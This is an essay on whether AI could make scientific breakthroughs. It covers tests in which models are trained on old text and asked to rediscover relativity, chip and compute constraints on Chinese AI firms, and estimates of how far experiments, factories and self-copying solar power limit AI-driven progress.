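The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that it moved about 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) further per century than Newton's law of gravity predicted. They kept Newton's law and, as Zahavy (2026) recounts in *LLMs can’t jump*, supposed that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. They had good reason to, because the same kind of reasoning about Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

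There were other explanations. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton thought, in proportion to $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead of $1/r^2$. This makes the orbit turn by an extra $\pi\delta$ radians per revolution. Mercury's discrepancy is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ radians per revolution, so a $\delta$ of $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ accounts for it. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger blamed dust near the sun. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, gives an extra turn of

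$$\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the strength of gravity, $M$ the sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how elongated it is. This also comes to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

New observations largely ruled out Vulcan when astronomers photographed the sky near the sun during eclipses and found no such planet. But Ernest Brown ruled out Hall's law in 1903 by calculating what it implied for the moon's motion, which astronomers had already measured. In that case better reasoning made a new observation unnecessary, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

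Reasoning also helps us choose between Einstein's theory and the dust theory. Suppose an unknown quantity of dust was equally likely to produce any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100. The observed 43 then had a 1 in 100 chance under the dust theory but was nearly certain under Einstein's, which has no adjustable number. By Bayes' theorem, this old observation favours Einstein's theory by about 100 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Mercury's orbit had already shown the theory to be clearly correct. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

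But an unbiased machine would sometimes need to test new predictions too. If it tried a million theories, each with a one in a hundred chance of giving the right figure for Mercury, about 10,000 would pass. It could discard some that were needlessly complicated or contradicted other measurements. Testing predictions about something nobody had measured would narrow down the rest, and might be the only way to do so.

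Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Einstein waited eight years for a test on new data, which came with the eclipse of 1919, and that the wait blocked no real progress. Those eight years start in 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the bending of starlight that general relativity implies. The correct theory was tested less than four years after he completed it. Astronomers tried to measure the bending at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but rain and the outbreak of war stopped them. A good measurement would have contradicted his 1911 prediction and might have led him to re-examine his equations sooner.

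Reasoning is less able to make up for missing evidence when the question is about a particular thing rather than a general law. Better theorists might have realised before 1995 that a giant planet could circle its star in four days, but they could not have deduced that 51 Pegasi had such a planet.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911, then seeing whether it could derive general relativity. He proposed this as a test of general AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. To pass, the model would have to arrive at something equivalent to Einstein's equations of November 1915:

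$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{ik} R = -\kappa T_{ik}$$

The left side describes how space and time curve, and the right side describes the matter and energy that curve them.

In *The Einstein Test* (2025), David Benrimoh and colleagues proposed a broader test and treated success on it as a strong sign of superintelligence. By May 2026 they had worked out a protocol in which developers submit their system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough. The committee gathers what people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything that came later. The testers explain which problems scientists were stuck on.

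A team of experts then acts as the system's research assistants. When the system requests an experimental result, the team supplies it if scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment was beyond the methods of the time, the system may design its own approach, which the team must carry out.

The system's requests would help distinguish the obstacles. If it succeeded without requesting any experiments, the existing evidence was sufficient and only better reasoning was missing. If it needed a result that scientists could have obtained but hadn't, evidence was missing. If it had to devise a new method of measurement, tools were missing.

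Almost all the evidence about gravity that Einstein used to develop general relativity was available in 1911, so that evidence was enough for at least one person to reach the theory. Better reasoning could have produced it sooner. Zahavy describes how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1913, then rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake delayed the theory by about two years, and correcting it required no new observation.

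We could use the protocol to learn more about discoveries that took decades. A system trained on text from before 1908 could look for a way to show that bacteria combine traits from two parents, which would test Zuckerman and Lederberg's claim that the experiment was feasible by then. Testers should also include ideas that proved false, such as sunken land bridges between continents, because a system that accepts every bold theory will accept the correct ones too.

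### How much of the answer was known in 1911?

By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, which deals with observers moving at constant speeds. He had also realized, in 1907, that acceleration mimics gravity. Mathematicians had studied curved spaces for more than half a century. A model with a 1911 training cutoff would therefore start with several of the main ideas of general relativity.

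Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot make the "jump" from experience to new assumptions. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but could not have come up with those assumptions. Newton's law was so accurate that a system looking for errors in its predictions would have had little reason to replace it, and might have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan. In Zahavy's view, Einstein got further by imagining physical situations, which a model that only manipulates text can't do. If this is right, a model that derived general relativity from text written up to 1911 would be weaker evidence than it seems that models can make the jump, because Einstein had already made much of it by then.

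*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) considers Max Planck's discovery that energy comes in discrete amounts. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Physicists can patch a theory to account for a small discrepancy, like the one in Mercury's orbit, but they have to change their assumptions when the discrepancy is unlimited. A strong reasoner should therefore be more likely to find a new theory where the accepted one fails badly than where a small patch would do.

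### Models trained on old text

Current models have read about relativity, and disguising a question does not always stop them from recognising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the data, as Einstein's relativity did and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory did not. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the questions used the real names and 48 per cent when they didn't, which is about the same as guessing. Even then, it chose correctly every time on relativity because it recognised the formula.

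Michael Hla, an independent researcher, avoided this by training a model, called Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, only on text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model has 3.29 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the Hugging Face description of one version. Hla then trained it on physics texts and questions, and finally rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

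Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. When Hla described the effect to the model, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's proposal. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment in which someone in a closed lift cannot tell acceleration from gravity. But 张, summarising a report in *Nature*, says the model failed in most cases and usually imitated the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

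Hugging Face lists a physics score of 0.58 for this version and mentions a better one, but does not explain the scale. Even a high score would be hard to interpret, because Hla had already trained the model on the same kind of problem.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a larger model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. That cutoff is too late for a test on relativity, which was well known by then. The team instead tested whether Talkie could learn to write programs in Python, which did not exist until decades later. They showed it a few examples, gave it 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. It solved only very simple ones. In one case, the example program encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoder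 by changing a plus sign to a minus.

For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM and compared several models trained on old text using a school science test, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text | Score on harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 23.9% |
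| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | Mostly modern text | 51.6% |

The models got these scores before any training to follow instructions or solve physics problems, so Hla's finished model may have known more science than its score suggests. The modern wording of the questions also puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, on common sense, in the style of about 1800, GPT-1900's score rose from 32 to 36 per cent and Qwen's fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Even so, a model is a very poor substitute for Einstein if it starts out no better than chance at school science.

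### Leaks and gaps in the training text

If the training data contained even a single passage about curved space, a model that appeared to derive the idea might only be recalling it. An early version of Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the larger one had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated books or introductions that editors added later. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series that began before 1913. Their filter had let in later volumes because it used the date of the first.

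Modern AI can also pass on later knowledge when it helps train a model. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to grade Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this inevitably influenced its behaviour, and an earlier version of Talkie replied in lists after such training. Luo and colleagues say that Hla's model learned to follow instructions from answers written by a modern model. For TypewriterLM, they allowed only answers made from the words of a historical passage and a short list of common words.

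The training text can also leave out things that people did know. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that events became harder to predict well before 1840 for a Classical Chinese model with that cutoff, partly because many of its court chronicles ended in 1820. Language causes a similar gap in physics. Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, but Einstein published his early work on relativity in German. A model trained only on English text up to 1911 might fail because that text didn't include the papers he started from.

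Old books also have to go through text-recognition software, which makes many mistakes. With the same amount of computing, models trained on its raw output reached 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections to the text raised the figure to 70 per cent.

As of early December 2026, no larger model trained on old text seems to have been tested on relativity. In April, Levine and colleagues hoped to release one that summer comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They thought they could eventually collect enough text to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT, though it would still be far weaker than the best models of 2026.

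### What a small model's failure shows

Hla's result is good evidence that a small model can write plausible physics without being able to extend it. Einstein succeeded with the same observations, so the result is almost no evidence that they were insufficient. It also can't show that a much larger model would fail.

A model may also assign a high probability to a good answer that it cannot write. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing answers. Testers could therefore also check whether a model trained on old text assigns a higher probability to Einstein's theory than to rival theories. That would be a much easier task than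 producing the theory, since somebody else would have had to think of it.

A success could be misleading too, because whoever chooses the observations gives away part of the answer. Suppose physicists in 1900 knew of 1,000 experimental results, and three of them together pointed to a new theory. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from 1,000, so a tester who shows the model only the right three has done most of the searching. Telling the model about the lift thought experiment gives away even more, because it contains Einstein's central idea of 1907.

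*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. Under the assumptions of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier theory, a model has practically no chance of producing a true statement that was absent from its training text. The paper makes discovery possible by assuming instead that new truths lie on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it. Someone who selects the observations for a model also shows it where part of that frontier lies.

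Testers could give the model everything from the period and let it decide what needs explaining, but they would still have to keep out later knowledge. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws, which no model can have read about. Testers could vary the number of observations in these worlds and measure how many fewer a better reasoner needs. If AI systems did well there but found no comparable theories in the real world, the theories still to be found might be too complicated or too hard to test.

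Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues tried something similar with Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, they gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems, and the model came up with a different, incorrect law for each one. All the systems obeyed Newton's law, so this model did not fail for lack of evidence.

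## Whether an AI could supply missing tools and production capacity

An AI that derived general relativity in 1911 would still have had no way to detect a gravitational wave. People would first have had to invent the laser, which came in 1960, and then spend decades working on mirrors, vacuum pipes and protection from vibration. Today, the same AI would need only permission from LIGO's owners to use its detectors.

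When a tool or factory exists but belongs to somebody else, an AI can try to get access by paying, persuading or finding another owner, so the problem is one of audience. When no such tool or factory exists, somebody has to build it, often with machines that also don't exist yet.

Asking whether the owner's consent would be enough helps to tell the two situations apart. In 1941 Pfizer already owned deep tanks for growing mould, but its consent alone would not have produced much penicillin, because the Oxford mould made only traces of the drug when submerged.

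Often the production capacity exists but is too small. If the world's chip factories are already running at full speed, a newcomer can get chips quickly by outbidding another customer, but increasing the total supply requires new factories, which typically take years to build.

### Chinese AI firms and American chips

China has strong AI researchers and plenty of electricity, but it cannot make many advanced chips. The technology company Huawei owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus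 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity.

The gap in production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In the full report, Epoch AI, the research group that published both estimates, projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips will be much weaker on average.

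Huawei's most pressing shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, because its processors would be too weak. Better processors require more advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI does not expect China to make these machines itself until after 2030.

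The Dutch company ASML makes the best lithography machines and sells them to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but export controls prevent it from selling them to China. Chinese firms are therefore short of production capacity, and they can end the shortage only by recreating the machines and the network of suppliers behind them.

Chinese firms partly got round the refusal by renting foreign computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported in October that they had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s, more than Huawei was likely to produce all year. Its forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

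On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted such rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence.

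*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the Chinese company Moonshot, who said that it releases a major model about every six months and expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Its rival Z.AI has already fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at stopping others from training models on their models' answers. Z.AI has meanwhile released an improved version of a smaller model, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times as large.

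A chip shortage has so far slowed these firms without stopping them, and clever design seems to have made up for part of it. But the firms could rent a great deal of computing power until November, so their progress is weak evidence of what researchers could do without it. Where nobody restricts access, capacity can grow quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

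### The case for a firm limit

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, argues that many problems in science and engineering are slow mainly because of physical work, and uses a rule from computer design called Amdahl's law to estimate the effect. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $S$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/S}$$

If AI speeds up only a fraction $f$ of the work, overall progress can become at most $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, however much AI speeds up that fraction. Duraisamy guesses that AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work in pure mathematics, which would allow progress to become up to ten times as fast. For commercial aviation the guess is 30 per cent, which gives a limit of about 1.4 times. Engineers would still have to build prototypes and test them for thousands of hours, manufacturers would need new production lines,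 and airlines would have to replace their fleets.

The limit holds only if the physical share of the work stays the same. An AI that found a shorter test or directed a robot would speed up some of the work that Duraisamy leaves out. Duraisamy acknowledges that the proportions could change this way.

Lack of practical knowledge is another obstacle. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that much of what experts know is not in any book. It quotes the writer Dan Wang, who observes that an inexperienced cook won't produce a great dish even with a good kitchen and a detailed recipe. The Japanese companies that made a usable home video recorder had learned from years of manufacturing. An AI with no record of such experience would have to gain it by running real machines or working with people who already had it.

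### The case for a delay

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is much more optimistic about the pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

In Forethought's simplest model, which counts only thinking, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Its conservative forecast is that AI research effort would grow ten-million-fold in the ten years after matching human research effort, which would far exceed the requirement.

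Forethought's model treats extra thinking as a substitute for equipment. Under Amdahl's law, thinking cannot replace equipment, so AI would have to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work to make progress ten times as fast, however much thinking it does. Forethought assumed, rather than measured, its allowance for experiments and equipment, so its calculation cannot show which view is right.

Extra thinking would probably help. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human research into choosing the most useful experiments, reanalyze existing data, and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would also have a strong reason to buy more equipment. Forethought adds that rapid progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine or particle physics. That could keep up the average pace of technology, but it would not help a particular idea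 that needs a factory.

Forethought also expects AI to do more of the building. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories that can make more robots, and finally very small machines assemble structures from the bottom up. The amount of physical labour available might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than it can collect the energy to make the copy's solar panels.

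### How fast could a power system copy itself?

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Damon Binder works out how the energy needed to make solar panels limits economic growth. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 units a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than about 10 per cent a day.

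Today's solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, largely because their builders want them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designed a system to last one year. Robots would roll out thin plastic sheets containing perovskite, a material that absorbs light well even in a very thin layer, and peg them to the ground with steel staples. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

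The factories that make these parts also take energy to build, and this matters more the faster the economy grows, because each factory has had less time to repay its own cost. If $g$ is the growth rate per day, Binder's limit for this design works out as

$$10.4\,g + 154\,g^2 = 1$$

The first term covers the power system and the second covers the factories. Solving for $g$ gives about 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. The four designs Binder compared had doubling times of 9 to 23 days.

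These figures are the growth rates that energy supply would allow, not forecasts of actual growth. They assume that robots do all the work, that factories are close together with almost no waiting between steps, and that engineers have made decades' worth of improvements. Nobody yet makes this kind of solar cell on a large scale. One battery component would have to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only over hundreds of hours. Building about 100 terawatts of such capacity, less than three doublings from the world's present 18 terawatts, would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium. More iodine is available from seawater, and other designs might not need caesium.

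Binder also thinks that robots and computer chips could limit growth more than energy does, because they have longer supply chains. Huawei's difficulties support this. On Binder's figures, even an economy in which robots did all the work would take at least about seven months to double with today's production methods, or seventeen months if it ran on solar power.

Fast copying also can't begin until the first factory exists. If the number of robot factories doubled every three weeks, one could become a thousand in thirty weeks. But if the first took five years to build, nearly nine-tenths of the total time would pass before copying began. Forethought expects this early stage to be fairly gradual, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. Fast copying would also do very little for a scientist who needs only one new instrument.

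### Estimating one technology at a time

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, July 2026) proposed a way to make such arguments more specific. Researchers would precisely define one technology, such as a probe that could land in another star system, build copies of itself and launch them towards other stars. They would state how many AI workers there were, how fast they worked and what machines they controlled, then estimate how much time or what resources this workforce would need. Epoch AI knew of only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

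Epoch AI suggests that researchers start by considering a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what a system far more intelligent than people would do. This method is better at showing that something could be built quickly than that it must take a long time. If the billion AIs could build it in three years, a more intelligent workforce could too, but if they needed thirty years, a more intelligent workforce might still find a shortcut.

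Even a finding that something could be built quickly depends on a complete list of its parts. Crawford described the draisine as wood with iron tyres and overlooked its brass bearings. Someone estimating how long an interstellar probe would take to build could easily overlook much more.

### Rockets and molecular machines

The proposal is a form of exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build before they have the means to build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, did this for space travel in 1903. He showed that the speed a rocket can gain is

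$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with fuel and $m_1$ is its mass without.

Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so a rocket would have to weigh about six times as much with fuel as without, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. Gunpowder gives roughly 1 kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 3,000 times as much with fuel as without. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuels might work and that gunpowder would not.

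Epoch AI notes that a rocket first reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation. Anyone who accepted Newton's laws could check the equation, so evidence was not the main thing he lacked. He lacked tools in the broad sense, since nobody had a working liquid-fuelled engine until Robert Goddard flew a small rocket in 1926. He also lacked an audience, since few people outside Russia read his work. Hermann Oberth in Germany reached similar conclusions independently and published them in 1923.

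The German army began funding serious rocket development in the early 1930s, and its V-2 rocket reached space in 1944. An earlier backer might have made that possible sooner, although engineers in 1903 would have had worse alloys, pumps and gyroscopes. An AI in 1903 might not have needed convincing, but it would still have had to develop and test engines. Production capacity mattered too. James Dewar first made liquid hydrogen in 1898, in tiny amounts, and no rocket burning it reached orbit until 1963.

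The other main success Epoch AI cites is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years before they existed. In 1945 Clarke showed that such satellites were possible and correctly worked out their orbit, but he didn't foresee how engineers would build them. He expected them to have crews. The transistor, invented two years later, made it much easier to build electronics that could run for years without repairs.

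Molecular manufacturing is a harder case. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that people could build machines out of molecules, and published detailed designs in 1992. The machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them, assembling objects almost atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too large and too sticky to control each atom. Drexler answered that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins, and Forethought also cites cells as proof that some molecular manufacturing is possible. But building proteins in water is a much narrower ability than building almost any stable structure.

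Drexler's designs lack tools, because nobody has a machine precise enough to build the first one. They also lack evidence, because nobody can yet test whether they would work well enough to be useful, so nobody knows whether his more ambitious claims are correct. Tsiolkovsky looks like a clear case only because later engineers proved him right. Epoch AI also admits that it chose examples that suited its argument.

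AI may already have helped with an early step. In 1981 Drexler suggested starting with designed proteins, which were then far beyond anyone's ability to make. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins with computers, and his laboratory now uses AI to do it. A laboratory can order DNA that encodes a new protein and have bacteria make it, so this step relies on existing equipment.

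### AI-designed materials

AI can propose new materials much faster than chemists can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found about 381,000 new crystals that should be stable, meaning that they should not break down into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about one in 500. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so that fraction is not a success rate.

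Automated laboratories might narrow this gap. A-Lab, a robotic system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, heats them and examines the results with X-rays. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had misidentified many known compounds. The robots had increased the laboratory's capacity to make samples, but the laboratory still needed a reliable way to identify them.

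A similar problem arose with MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers described in January 2025. MatterGen designs materials to have a chosen property. The researchers asked it for a material with a certain resistance to compression, and their collaborators made one whose resistance was within 20 per cent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the material was the same as a compound known since 1972.

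Automated laboratories have done better at improving a known process. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which tested tens of thousands of mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of making one protein by 40 per cent. The penicillin researchers at Peoria also found corn-steep liquor by trial and error, with far fewer trials. GPT-5 could run its experiments because Ginkgo already had the robots and was willing to let an AI direct them.

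### AI-designed drugs

AI has shortened the early stages of drug development. The company Insilico Medicine says it chose 22 drug candidates between 2021 and 2024, typically taking 12 to 18 months and making only 60 to 200 molecules for each. It says the usual time is two and a half to four years.

One of Insilico's drugs, rentosertib, is for a disease that scars the lungs. In 2025 researchers published a trial of 71 patients in which lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients. Insilico began the project in 2019 and had a candidate drug about 18 months later, so most of the project's time has gone on testing.

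Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues counted 75 molecules from AI-focused companies that had entered human trials by the end of 2023. In the table, phase I trials mainly test safety, and phase II trials look for signs that a drug works.

| Project | Designed or predicted | Made | Tested | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME, 2023 | 381,000 crystals | 736, by other laboratories | No overall count | None reported at the time |
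| A-Lab, 2023 | 58 targets | 41, though critics say none was new | Identity checked with X-rays | None reported at the time |
| Drugs from AI-focused companies, to the end of 2023 | No overall count | At least 75 | 21 of 24 passed phase I, and 4 of 10 passed phase II | None approved by the end of 2025 |

Roughly half of all drugs pass phase I, so 21 out of 24 is a good result for AI-discovered drugs. Their phase II result, four out of ten, is about average, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. A plausible explanation is that AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which biological process a drug should change to treat a disease. If so, the later failures come from missing evidence about the disease rather than a shortage of drug candidates.

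Faster design alone saves little time. If a drug takes three years to design and eight to test, cutting design to one year reduces the total from eleven years to nine. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could raise the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, trials with the same hospitals and volunteers would yield twice as many useful drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.
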